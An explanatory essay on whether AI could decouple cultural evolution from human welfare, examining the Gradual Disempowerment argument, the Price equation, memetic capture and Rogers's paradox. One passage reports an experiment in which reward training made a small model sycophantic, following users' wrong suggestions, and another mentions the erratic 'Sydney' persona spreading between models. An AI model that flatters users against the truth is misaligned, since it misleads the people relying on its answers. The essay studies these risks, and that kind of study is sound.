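# Could AI Separate Culture from Human Welfare? What Cultural Evolution Theory and Machine Culture Research Say

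## The argument that AI could separate culture from human welfare

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, such as beliefs, skills, customs, stories, tools and values. Researchers study it with ideas and mathematics from evolutionary biology because these vary, pass from person to person, and become more or less common, much as inherited traits do. Until recently, people did almost all of the learning and teaching. AI systems now write text, answer questions, recommend what to read and watch, and train on one another's output. Some researchers argue that this could weaken the connection between what spreads in a culture and what is good for the people in it.

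*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the argument that AI could separate culture from human welfare precisely enough to examine step by step. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each, without machines suddenly seizing power. Its discussion of culture relies on the vocabulary of cultural evolution.

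### Variants, carriers and a soup recipe

In 2005, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the modern field, defined culture as information that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning, and that can affect how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats this definition as fairly typical. Social learning is any learning that others influence. In practice, it is hard to separate from individual learning, in which someone works something out alone by trial and error.

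A cultural variant is one version of an idea, practice, value or artefact that competes with other versions to be learned and kept, such as a particular recipe for lentil soup. Anyone who holds the variant and can pass it on is its carrier, or host. A cook who adds lemon, or who misremembers the amount of salt, creates variation. Transmission happens when she teaches the recipe to her son, when a neighbour asks how she makes the soup, or when a television chef shows it to a million viewers. Learning from a parent is called vertical transmission, and learning from peers, other adults or the media is called non-vertical. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that transmission between peers produces faster change than transmission from parents. For example, a neighbour can pass the recipe on next week, while the son may not have children to teach for thirty years.

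In selection, some versions become common and others disappear because people prefer to adopt or keep certain ones. Whether people keep a version matters as much as whether they learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson in which a variant's success depends partly on whether it stays in use. It gives the example of home cooks, who try many recipes, make most of them once or twice, and return to a few for years. Chance also affects which versions survive. A good soup recipe can disappear because the only cook who knew it never wrote it down. Change through chance copying alone is called neutral drift.

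A soup recipe can spread even if it harms the people who eat it. Suppose a version with three times the salt tastes better. Guests ask for it, it replaces the milder version, and over the years it raises the blood pressure of everyone who eats it. A version that made guests violently ill the same evening would not spread. The argument about AI concerns this difference between slow and immediate harm, and how it changes when machines produce and select some of the culture.

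### Three fields that study the question

Dual-inheritance theory treats genes and culture as two interacting systems of inheritance. Its mathematics dates from 1973, when the Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published two models in which children could acquire traits from their parents by learning as well as through genes, and could also learn from unrelated adults. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) recounts that public claims that genes determine intelligence provoked the work. Parents and children may also resemble each other because of what the parents teach. Boyd, an anthropologist, and Richerson, a human ecologist, joined the field in the 1970s and published an influential book in 1985. They added psychology to the models, such as learners who prefer whatever the majority does. The field mainly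 studies what happens to a population over many generations when its members learn by a given rule, and how culture and genes then affect each other. It accepts a model as evidence if the model's assumptions about learning hold up in fieldwork and experiments. In an early test in 1986, the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza studied how the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, acquire practical skills, and estimated that learning from parents was extremely important. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* shows that Boyd and Richerson at first withheld judgement on whether culture works for or against the genes of its carriers. Their early papers proposed to model the relationship rather than assume a conflict.

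Memetics starts instead from Richard Dawkins's proposal in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that evolution will occur wherever something is copied with variation and selection, whatever it is made of. He called anything copied this way a replicator and coined the word "meme" for the cultural kind. Memes are "selfish" only in the sense that the ones that get copied persist, whatever their effect on anyone else. The central question is therefore who or what benefits when a practice spreads. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) distinguishes memetics from dual-inheritance theory by how each answers this question. In her view, genes remain the ultimate beneficiary in dual-inheritance theory. As evidence for memetics, memeticists look for practices that keep spreading although no person or group benefits. Blackmore's example is a study by Hofhuis and Boudry, who looked for anyone who profited from the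 witch persecutions around Trier and found nobody.

Such cases stayed rare. Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, asked his fellow memeticists for one conclusive case study and told them to do less grand theorising. The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005 and published 41 original studies before it closed for lack of good submissions. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, argues that memeticists spent too long debating what memes are and too little time testing hypotheses about them. He adds that, contrary to a common impression, dual-inheritance theorists in the rival field never denied that some cultural variants harm their carriers, but declined to make this central to their theory before they had the evidence.

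The study of machine culture is much younger. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) named the field in *Machine culture*, using the term for culture that machines generate or mediate. Several of these researchers, including Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath, had worked on dual-inheritance theory. Where Richerson and Boyd had people learning from "other members of their species", Brinkmann and colleagues write only of "other individuals", which allows for the new possibility of learning from a chatbot. Their central question is how intelligent machines alter variation, transmission and selection. Researchers in the field use records of human behaviour before and after a machine arrives, and controlled experiments. In one experiment, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes in *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), people could learn a strategy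 that a machine had found, and in most groups later generations of participants kept using it. This shows that machines can add something lasting, and in this case useful, to human culture. The experiment was not about harm, and the field has so far given little attention to welfare as such. Brinkmann and colleagues do mention welfare in a table of tentative conjectures, where they suggest that AI models which adapt to market demand may give rise to appealing apps that serve human welfare to varying degrees.

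### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from all three fields. From Boyd and Richerson they take the picture of competing variants, and the idea that rivalry between communities weeds out the worst ones. Their comparison of some variants to parasites is close to memetics. For what AI already does to the making and sharing of culture they cite Brinkmann and colleagues' paper. Their introduction sets out the case about economy, culture and state together as six numbered claims. The section on culture leaves its own steps unnumbered, but they come to this:

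1. Cultural variants spread when carriers copy and keep them, whether or not they do people good.
2. The carriers have been people, so harm to people has limited the spread of harmful variants: (a) through individual choice, since people could refuse a variant or give it up, and (b) through the failure of groups that bore too heavy a burden.
3. AI systems can take over producing variants, passing them on and choosing among them.
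4. Selection then favours what suits AI systems, and harm to people no longer limits spread.
5. AI also speeds up cultural change, beyond people's ability to develop defences.

Premise 1 applies a familiar point about biology to culture. Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, whether or not they improve animals' welfare. Animals often do reasonably well anyway, because pain leads them to avoid injury and enjoyment of food leads them to eat enough. Kulveit and colleagues think culture has been good for people in a similarly indirect way. Recipes, crafts, money and methods of settling quarrels often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Other cultural variants spread by coercion or by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology.

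"Limited" in premise 2 means that there is a ceiling on harm. This allows for a great deal of misery below the ceiling, and Kulveit and colleagues say outright that ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide. Part (a) is also weaker than it may sound. A variant has needed some appeal to individuals, but the appeal could come from real usefulness, emotional pull, or a quirk of judgement that leads people to want what is bad for them. The salty soup meets this condition easily. Part (b) is meant to remove harmful variants that satisfy (a), because a community that a practice has badly weakened loses out to its neighbours, and the practice disappears with it. This idea is old in dual-inheritance theory. Richerson and Boyd wrote in 2005, in a passage that *Trust and Cooperation* quotes, that beliefs which lead to early death or social stigma will disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call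 the combined protection an imperfect guardrail. They mention one further safeguard, the deliberate steering of culture through schools, criticism and content moderation, which also depends on people doing the steering.

The printing press changed how culture spreads, the video camera changed how people make it, and web analytics changed how they track it, but people still did the reading, judging and retelling. According to premise 3, AI is new because it could replace human thought in every one of those roles. Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons to expect that it will. AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, which few human friends can. AI makes songs and stories cheaply and to individual taste. Once a large share of conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who abstain lose company. And as AI systems come to make up more of the audience for published work,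 human writers may start to write for them, as many now write for recommendation algorithms.

Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that, in place of human taste, selection should favor variants that AI systems easily understand, easily transmit, or benefit from. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that later models from other companies reproduced with little prompting. The second is that machines could remove a limit on ideologies hostile to human life. Such an ideology used to need many living people to believe and teach it, which limited how far it could go. If machines can hold and spread it, the ruin of its human followers need not slow it down. Neither claim depends on an AI system with hostile plans, since each system might do what its operators asked while the culture as a whole moved away from what people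 need.

Kulveit and colleagues intend premise 5, unlike the others, to hold even if cultural variants still succeed only by appealing to people. The danger then lies in how well and how fast AI can search for things that appeal. Companies already use A/B testing, showing different users two versions of something and keeping the one that performs better. With far more computing power, the same method could find weak points in human judgement more efficiently and produce more gripping conspiracy theories or more absolute moral doctrines. More attractive but worse alternatives could replace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests. People do develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, such as the wariness most now feel towards spam email, but slowly and after some damage. In the kitchen example, a machine would try ten thousand soups a day on human guests and serve more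 of whatever they finish, so the guests would still be choosing. Someone who rejects premise 4 because they think AI systems will always cater to human tastes therefore still has to answer premise 5.

### A weaker and a stronger conclusion

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the weaker one, which they call relative disempowerment, people lose influence over a culture that still serves them. AI systems make most films, lessons and news for human audiences, and fill many of the roles of advisers, colleagues and partners. Human art might flourish more than ever but matter less. The paper compares this with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped these cultures produce more elaborate art and build stronger ties between tribes, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this outcome is obviously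 bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to correct the culture's course, so "maladaptive cultural drift" might speed up.

"Drift" has two meanings in this literature. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used "cultural drift" to mean the part that chance plays in cultural change, which may be harmless. "Maladaptive cultural drift" is undirected or self-serving change that harms the people or groups who carry it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related warning from the economist Robin Hanson that, with less feedback to favour the variants that are better for people, drift could in time do catastrophic harm.

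In the stronger outcome, absolute disempowerment, culture no longer serves people. It might develop beyond what human minds can follow, so that people neither contribute to it nor get anything from it. Or it might become actively harmful, with people used as a resource in contests between networks of AI systems that they barely understand.

Premise 3 alone is almost enough to support the weaker conclusion, because people who no longer produce, transmit or choose most of their culture have lost influence over it, however pleasant it is. The stronger conclusion also requires premise 4, including its claim that harm to people stops affecting what spreads. Premise 5 without premise 4 supports an intermediate conclusion, that people keep choosing a culture that is bad for them.

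Whether that last case counts as a failure depends on the measure used. Kulveit and colleagues define the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what people want. The abstract of their January 2025 paper refers to "human interests", which the conference version changes to "human preferences". They also observe that culture shapes what people want. A culture that taught people to want harmful things could therefore satisfy their preferences but be bad for their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. Decoupling, the weakening of the link between a variant's spread and its effect on people's welfare, is a matter of degree. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, can express that degree exactly.

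### Which premises are matters of fact

Premise 1 is mostly conceptual. It follows from what it means for a variant to spread, because being copied and kept is different from doing good. How often a variant does one without the other is an empirical question. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about history. Testing part (a) requires studies of what people accept and refuse, while testing part (b) requires a record of groups that declined because of what they believed or did. Premise 3 is also empirical. Part of it concerns what AI systems can do now, which researchers can check, and part is a forecast of how much people will hand over to them.

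Premise 4 is partly logical and partly empirical. If harm to people limited the spread of variants only because people were the carriers, it follows that replacing the carriers removes the limit. Whether that was the only reason is an empirical question, because AI systems run on electricity, money and hardware that people for now supply, and a culture that ruined those people might still hinder its own spread. It is also an empirical question whether AI systems select differently from people at all, since they learn from human writing and companies train them to please human users. Premise 5 is entirely empirical. It compares the speed of cultural change under AI with the speed of human correction, and neither is easy to measure. Brinkmann and colleagues list determining what share of cultural change is due to algorithms among the major open problems of their field.

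## What it means for culture to come apart from human interests

Premises 1, 2 and 4 compare how well a cultural variant spreads with how good it is for people, so checking them requires measuring both. Either is easy to confuse with a third quantity, the number of children people raise, because the mathematics of cultural evolution grew out of genetics.

Cultural fitness is the number of new carriers a variant gains through one carrier, and genetic fitness is the number of surviving offspring a carrier has. Neither is the same as welfare. Cultural and genetic fitness can diverge widely, as with celibacy, which *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* (Ramsey and De Block, 2015) cites as a practice that many people take up although it is a biological dead end. A monk who persuades three novices to join his order has passed celibacy on three times but has no children. Smoking can have high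 cultural fitness and still reduce welfare, since one smoker can start several friends on a habit that shortens their lives. Genetic fitness and welfare diverge when a woman raises eight children and is exhausted and in constant pain by forty, while her childless sister lives long and contentedly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that because people learn from others besides their parents, a cultural trait can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who have it. This is how celibacy can survive as a custom, although a gene that made its carriers celibate would disappear with them. Traits can also spread among people who don't approve of them, such as smokers who wish they had never started. *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006), a commentary in a psychology journal, rejects the assumption that people will at least consider successful cultural traits worth having.

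Cultural fitness is harder to measure than biological fitness, which can be measured by counting offspring. Ramsey and De Block discuss a T-shirt design, whose fitness could be measured by the number of shirts printed, the number sold, or the number of people who start wearing one. They would count each person once, however many shirts that person owns, just as a botanist comparing white and purple foxgloves counts plants rather than flowers. They also distinguish a variant's transmissibility, the chance that someone who encounters it adopts it, from its stickiness, the chance that they keep it. A catchy variant that people soon drop does well when they have few opportunities to learn, but a less catchy one that they keep can overtake it when they have many.

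Ramsey and De Block count only biological organisms, so an idea that circulated solely among machines would have a cultural fitness of zero. The natural way to extend their count to AI is to treat a machine as a carrier when a variant has lastingly changed its behaviour, the condition they already use to tell culture from passing communication. A new model that picks up a habit from an older model's output during training would be a new carrier. Ten thousand servers running the same model would be more like ten thousand T-shirts in one wardrobe, which don't count as separate carriers.

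### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parent and offspring. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture. He imagines an older generation and a younger one, in which every younger person learns from five elders and gives equal weight to each. An elder's cultural fitness is the number of younger people who learn from that elder. Everyone also has a score, g, for how far they do the things that lead to many surviving children in their surroundings. The equation is then:

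w̄ × Δḡ = β(w,g) × var(g) + E(w × Δg)

- w is one elder's cultural fitness, and w̄ is the average over all the elders, which is 5 here.
- ḡ is the average score of a generation, and Δḡ is the change in that average from the elders to the learners.
- var(g) is the variance of the elders' scores: the average squared distance from their mean. It is zero if everyone behaves alike.
- β(w,g) is the slope of cultural fitness on g, or how many more learners an elder tends to have for each extra point of g.
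- Δg, without the bar, is the difference between the learners' scores and the score of the elder they learned from. E(w × Δg) is the average of this difference over the elders after multiplying each one's difference by that elder's number of learners, so that popular teachers count for more.

The selection term is the product of slope and variance, which equals the covariance between cultural fitness and g. In this framework, selection means that this covariance is not zero. The last part is the transmission term.

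Suppose that half the elders score 12 and half score 8. The mean is 10 and the variance is 4, because everyone is two points from the mean. The high scorers are busy with their children and attract four learners each, while the low scorers attract six. Mean fitness is therefore 5, and each extra point of g reduces the number of learners by 0.5, so β is −0.5. The selection term is −0.5 × 4 = −2. Suppose also that learners score 0.2 points higher on average than the elders they learned from, because they notice what works and adjust. The transmission term is this gain multiplied by mean fitness, or 0.2 × 5 = +1. The two terms sum to −1, and dividing by mean fitness gives a fall of 0.2 per generation, from 10 to 9.8. If learners improved on their elders by 0.4 instead, the transmission term would be +2 and the average would stay at 10, even though the low scorers still attracted more learners.

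The equation makes no predictions, and Nettle calls it a tautology, because researchers can fill in its values only after the learning has taken place, and the slope may differ in the next generation. He finds it useful for distinguishing causes that look alike to an observer. Imitating people who are good at surviving would make β positive. Where pursuing prestige takes time away from having children, as in many modern careers, β can turn negative, which is one possible explanation for small families. The transmission term can work against either tendency, because people alter what they learn. Nettle thinks their evolved inclinations and their ability to learn from consequences make them somewhat resistant to practices that would greatly reduce their reproduction.

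This adds a third protection to the two named in premise 2. Individual refusal and the failure of overburdened groups both belong to the selection term, since someone whose community has collapsed has few learners. But people can also repair a bad practice while learning it, as a cook does when taking over a recipe and halving the salt. If machines took over passing on culture, this third protection would depend on what they change as they learn, which is separate from what they select.

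### From children to welfare

The arithmetic is the same whatever g measures. Here it measures how much a person's practices promote the welfare of everyone those practices affect, since a custom can suit the person who follows it and make the neighbours miserable.

The reason to expect learners to improve on what they receive does change. Natural selection shaped human inclinations to favour reproduction, so they serve welfare only where it overlaps with reproduction. A taste for salt helped people who could rarely get it. In a modern kitchen, the same taste leads cook after cook to add a little more, which makes the transmission term negative. Learning from consequences also works better for immediate harms than for slow ones, such as the salty soup's effect on blood pressure.

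With g as welfare, β measures the link that decoupling weakens. If healthier practices attract more learners, β is positive. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would be decoupling, even though selection would still favour welfare more weakly. β is a better measure of decoupling than the whole selection term, because that term also shrinks when practices vary less. If everyone in a town cooked the same soup, the selection term would be zero, however much people cared about their health.

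Decoupling comes in three grades. The first is a weak link, where β is near zero and a variant's benefit to people has little or no bearing on how far it spreads. This need not make anyone worse off. In the village above, if β were zero and learners still improved on their elders by 0.2, average welfare would rise by 0.2 per generation. A weak link does harm when people also stop correcting what they learn or change it for the worse.

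A reversed link means β is negative, so variants that are worse for people gain more carriers. If the scores in the worked example stand for welfare, people would have to improve each practice by 0.4 points per generation just to keep welfare from falling. Premise 5 fits this grade best. A machine that searches for whatever people find hardest to resist could make β more negative even if people still made all the choices. If it also shortened the time between generations, the same loss per generation would occur more often.

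The remaining grade, in which a variant needs no human carriers, differs in kind from a lower value of β. As long as people are the only carriers, a practice that kills them before they can teach it has a cultural fitness of zero. Spread can therefore increase with harm over a wide range of moderate harms, but it has to fall at the lethal end. This fall is the ceiling on harm in premise 2, and a single straight-line slope does not show it. If machines can hold and pass on a variant, the ceiling can disappear, but it might remain because machines select for human welfare or depend on people for electricity and repairs. A culture with no human carriers could even have a positive β, but there would be no guarantee that its worst variants destroy their own means of spreading.

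### What "drift" runs together

In neutral drift, some elders attract more learners than others by luck. The covariance is therefore rarely exactly zero in any one generation, but it has no consistent sign. When Nettle simulated learners who picked their teachers at random, it fluctuated around zero. Luck matters most in small populations. In a hamlet with six cooks, the best soup recipe can disappear when one cook dies, while in a city such accidents mostly cancel out.

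Directed selection changes a trait in the same direction across populations. If guests in twenty isolated villages all preferred salty soup, every village would end up with it, whereas chance alone would probably produce a variety of soups. Researchers do not always distinguish chance from direction in the same way. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the Price equation to online communities and puts random changes in a trait's frequency in the second term, where Nettle puts the systematic changes that learners make.

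Maladaptive cultural drift means a fall in how well culture serves people, whatever the cause. The cause could be a run of bad luck, a negative β, or unbiased copying errors in a practice so finely balanced that most accidental changes make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect hyper-engaging content, harmful ideologies and self-destructive customs to speed it up. Hyper-engaging content spreads because it attracts people, so this is a worry about directed selection, despite the word "drift". Hanson's warning about lost feedback is closer to a worry about a weak link. The two problems need different remedies. Archives and a diversity of communities protect good practices against bad luck, but they do much less against selection, because guests still choose the salty soup over the mild one, however well the mild recipe is preserved.

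### Where the terms can be measured

Nettle remarked in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that, after some forty years of theorising about Darwinian culture, he did not see journals of sociology, politics or history filling up with calculations of cultural fitness. His 2020 paper gives one reason. Fitness is a count of links from teacher to learner, but much cultural influence runs both ways. In his example, one person suggests an idea for a theory and a second writes a draft. The first reads it and sees that the theory needs revision, and the second then changes how she presents it. Each has repeatedly influenced the other, and neither is the other's cultural parent.

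Classic dual-inheritance models avoid the problem by assuming that a person acquires each trait once. Nettle accepts this assumption for the sounds of a native language, but not for moral judgements or political opinions, which people revise in discussion throughout their lives. A populist policy may appeal to people when they first hear it but lose their support once they debate it. Its fitness would then seem high if a researcher counted first impressions, but low if they counted the people who still supported it after a debate. Researchers could avoid this difficulty by tracking versions of a song or text instead of people, since a later version cannot influence an earlier one. But if each version draws a little on hundreds of others, the idea of a parent is no longer useful. Both difficulties arise in conversation with a chatbot, because the user's questions and the chatbot's answers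 influence each other, and each answer comes from a model trained on an enormous number of texts.

*Cultural selection* (Lewens, 2024) raises an objection that applies even to one-way influence. Lewens imagines an outgoing inventor with a poor gadget and a shy one with an excellent gadget. Everybody watches the outgoing inventor, thinks "I can do better", and builds something just like the shy inventor's gadget, which none of them has seen. If the outgoing inventor counts as the parent of all these gadgets, his bad design has very high cultural fitness, which is absurd. If he doesn't count because the gadgets are unlike his, then fitness is defined partly by resemblance, and the selection and transmission terms are no longer separate. Lewens finds this problem in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André and colleagues, 2014), which counts anyone who influenced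 a person's trait as a cultural ancestor.

Lewens offers researchers two ways to keep using the equation. They can speak loosely of cultural fitness, or they can apply the equation only to cases where productivity and resemblance are clearly distinct, such as the effect of a learned habit on how many biological children people have. The second option is rigorous, but it measures genetic fitness, so it cannot settle a question about welfare. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, are more confident. They grant that the equation has no definite empirical content but still consider it a suitable formal basis for the field. The doubts about the equation seem most serious for beliefs that people argue over, and much less serious for a recipe or a file with a traceable history. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration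 systems* uses the equation to compare the strength of selection in one such setting, where contributors modify shared work.

For a language model, researchers can estimate the selection term from a sample of the model's answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes rewarded answers more probable. The population consists of possible pairs of prompt and answer. A pair's fitness is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Researchers can get both probabilities from the model, so they don't have to guess who learned from whom.

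They tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggestion from the user, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, grew because agreeing usually led to the correct answer, and the estimated selection term closely tracked this growth.

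Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and it is a reason to interpret β cautiously, because a slope measures how two things vary together, whatever the reason. Harmful practices could spread because they accompany something people want. Good practices could have spread in the past for equally accidental reasons, and a change in technology might remove those reasons. However, the experiment tracked answers competing within one model, and nobody can look up such probabilities for a society of people and machines.

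### When culture shapes the preferences

Even with perfect records, someone has to score welfare, and their culture shapes how they judge it. Kulveit and colleagues concede this in a footnote, noting that the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. They say we can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect welfare, but they do not explain how to do this.

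The reply is convincing for hunger, chronic pain and the death of children, which are bad under almost any set of values. It is much less convincing for a choice between personal freedom and duty to one's family. It also doesn't help if welfare is measured by whether people get what they want, because a culture can change what they want.

Soubki and colleagues faced a technical version of this problem. Some traits are patterns inside a model, and training can change how the model represents them, so the same test may no longer measure the same thing after training. They kept the scoring rule fixed. A similar problem arises with welfare if each generation scores itself by its own standards. If grandchildren learn to love the saltiest soup, satisfaction rises along with the number of strokes, and the transmission term shows an improvement. A researcher can guard against this by scoring both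 generations twice, once by the old standards and once by the new. If both scorings show a loss, it does not matter that culture formed the preferences. If they disagree, choosing between them is a moral question that more data will not answer.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous route by which people could lose influence to AI. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise the displacement. Workers notice when they lose their jobs and voters notice when their votes stop counting, but people whose values have changed along with the culture may feel no loss. Sahoo therefore puts little trust in boycotts, elections or public consultations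 as safeguards, because they all depend on people objecting.

No survey could refute this claim in its strict form, because contentment would fit capture and complaints would only mean that capture was incomplete. The same reasoning could condemn any change that people have come to like, including the end of duelling. A testable version would be that people notice cultural losses to AI later, or less often, than economic losses of similar size. Sahoo's nearest precedent is social media algorithms, which Sahoo blames for radicalised politics and lost trust. People have complained loudly about both for years, which counts against a strong form of the testable version.

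Sahoo also proposes an outside measure, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It combines the human share of what people watch and read, the share of curation that humans oversee, the share of social time spent with other people, and the diversity of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture. Someone who spends thirty hours a week with people and ten with AI companions would score 0.75 on social time. If complaints rose as the index fell, the claim that cultural loss conceals itself would be wrong in that case.

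If the index fell and nobody complained, people might be captured or simply happy with the change. The index measures human influence, not welfare, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. Sahoo acknowledges that a community might also lower its own score by freely choosing more AI culture. Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. Distinguishing capture from contentment would require a welfare measure with a fixed scale, such as rates of illness or early death. If these rates rose because of the new culture while people reported no loss, that would be evidence of concealment. If the rates held steady or fell, it would be more likely that people had little to complain about.

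## How practices that harm their carriers spread among people

Dual-inheritance theorists studied premises 1 and 2(a), which concern only people, long before anyone applied them to AI. Their models strongly support premise 1, that variants can spread without benefiting people. Premise 2(a) is that people limit harm by refusing or abandoning bad variants, and the models support it mainly where people can notice the harm and trace it to its cause. In some circumstances, a practice even spreads better because it does not work.

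### Why people copy what they cannot check

Someone left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to build a kayak. Boyd and Richerson use this example in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* to explain why people depend so heavily on what others know. Inuit, Yupik and Aleut hunters had kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could sustain 7 knots, yet no single hunter could have designed one from scratch. Each generation copied the boats it saw and changed them slightly, and the useful changes added up over a long period.

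A young Aleut cannot easily tell whether his father's kayak is better than some other design. He can try one or two modifications and compare the few boats around him, but luck and the paddler's skill also affect how a boat performs. He therefore does best to copy existing designs almost exactly. Boyd and Richerson call this attitude credulity. They argue that it lets a culture improve over generations, but that learners who accept good practices without checking them will accept some bad ones too. In their view, evolution could not have removed this risk by giving people better judgement, because a mind that rejected every bad idea would need built-in knowledge of every environment people live in. They compare human judgement to the sense of taste. Bitterness is a useful warning of poison, but many poisons are not bitter, and bitter acorns become edible after cooking or leaching.

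People are sometimes safer ignoring their own judgement. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious damage over the years. A cook who skipped a tedious step because the food tasted fine would have no warning of the harm. She is better off following a tradition she cannot justify, but she would follow a pointless or harmful one just as readily.

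Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that it makes sense to believe warnings more readily than promises. Someone who wrongly ignores a warning about a poisonous berry may die, while someone who wrongly believes it loses only a snack. Claims about benefits have no such regular imbalance, so false warnings should spread more easily than false promises. People do check some of what they hear, but *The Agential View of Misfortune*, which discusses why many communities blame bad luck on sorcery, points out that scepticism takes effort, so people apply little of it to beliefs that everyone around them shares.

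### Rogers's paradox

Copying can benefit each person who does it without making the population any better off. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves how to behave, which takes effort and exposes them to danger. Others copy a member of the previous generation. While copiers are rare, most of the animals they copy have recently learned for themselves, so copiers get fairly fresh information with less effort and danger, and they leave more offspring. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older.

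Eventually copiers do only as well as the animals that learn for themselves, and natural selection stops favouring either. Because the animals that learn for themselves do no better than they would if nobody copied, average fitness is the same as it was before copying evolved.

McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, give a version that is easy to work through. If behaving correctly adds 10 units of fitness and finding out how takes away 4, an individual learner ends up with 6. A copier loses nothing but gains the 10 only if the copied behaviour still suits the environment. The two do equally well when 60% of behaviour in the population is correct, since 60% of 10 is 6. In general, they do equally well when the correct share is 1 − C/B, where B is the benefit of correct behaviour and C is the fitness lost in finding it out.

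If the environment changes in one generation out of ten, McElreath and Henrich's formula gives one individual learner for every five copiers. A more stable environment does not raise the 60%, because natural selection then favours more copiers until the advantage is gone. They conclude that gullibility can be an adaptation. They suspect that even Stone Age foragers, living in the conditions human minds evolved for, did many things that were silly for their genetic fitness.

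Rogers did not think this described human culture accurately, because culture has helped people settle habitats where their primate ancestors could not have survived. He listed four things his model left out that might explain the difference: successful individuals may attract more learners, learners may prefer useful behaviour, people may improve on what they copy, and they may choose between copying and experimenting depending on how good the available information is.

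Selective learners can avoid the paradox. If everyone in the example above copies first and experiments only when the copied behaviour fails, they lose the 4 units to experimenting only when the environment has just changed, which is one generation out of ten. Their average fitness is then 9.6 instead of 6. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* makes a related argument about human learning in general. If people copied naively for long enough, more sophisticated ways of learning should have replaced naive copying. Where naive copying persists, it may be a habit that suited past environments better than modern ones, or a result of the human mind's limits.

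The figure of 9.6 depends on learners knowing when something they copied has failed. A hunter whose kayak leaks finds out within minutes, but a family that relies on a charm against malaria may never learn that it doesn't work, since most days nobody falls ill. Boyd and Richerson note that new ideas spread between cultures more easily when people can try them out and observe the results. People can rarely do either with ways of organising a family, and they tend to keep to custom. Selective learning is therefore a good answer to Rogers for tools and food, but a much weaker one for medicine, marriage and religion.

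Copying may not benefit learners unless their companions are reasonably competent. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a modelling paper from July 2026, found that copying became reliably established only at intermediate levels of ability. When individuals knew too little, their behaviour was a poor guide for others, and when they knew a great deal, they had little need to copy. This seems at odds with how constantly people copy, given how capable they are, but the paper notes that people also keep changing the environment they have to cope with.

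### How much harm a practice can do and still spread

In Rogers's model, bad behaviour used to be good. Practices that were never good can also spread, and the harm they can do depends partly on who teaches whom. The following calculation illustrates this, but is simpler than published models.

Take a population of steady size, in which each carrier of an ordinary practice gains one new carrier on average. A rare new practice costs its carriers a share s of their children. A share v of all learning is from parents, and this route now brings v(1−s) new carriers instead of v. The rest is from peers, other adults and the media. These learners prefer the new practice by a margin b, so this route brings (1−v)(1+b) new carriers instead of 1−v. The practice spreads if its cultural fitness is above 1:

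v(1−s) + (1−v)(1+b) > 1

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves b(1−v) > vs. In words, the practice must gain more learners through its appeal than it loses through its carriers having fewer children. Dividing both sides by v gives the highest cost at which it can still spread:

s < b(1−v)/v

Suppose that learners outside the family prefer the practice by 10%, so b is 0.1. If 90% of learning is from parents, the practice can still spread while reducing the number of children its carriers have by up to about 1%. That limit rises to 10% if half of learning is from parents, and to 90% if only a tenth is.

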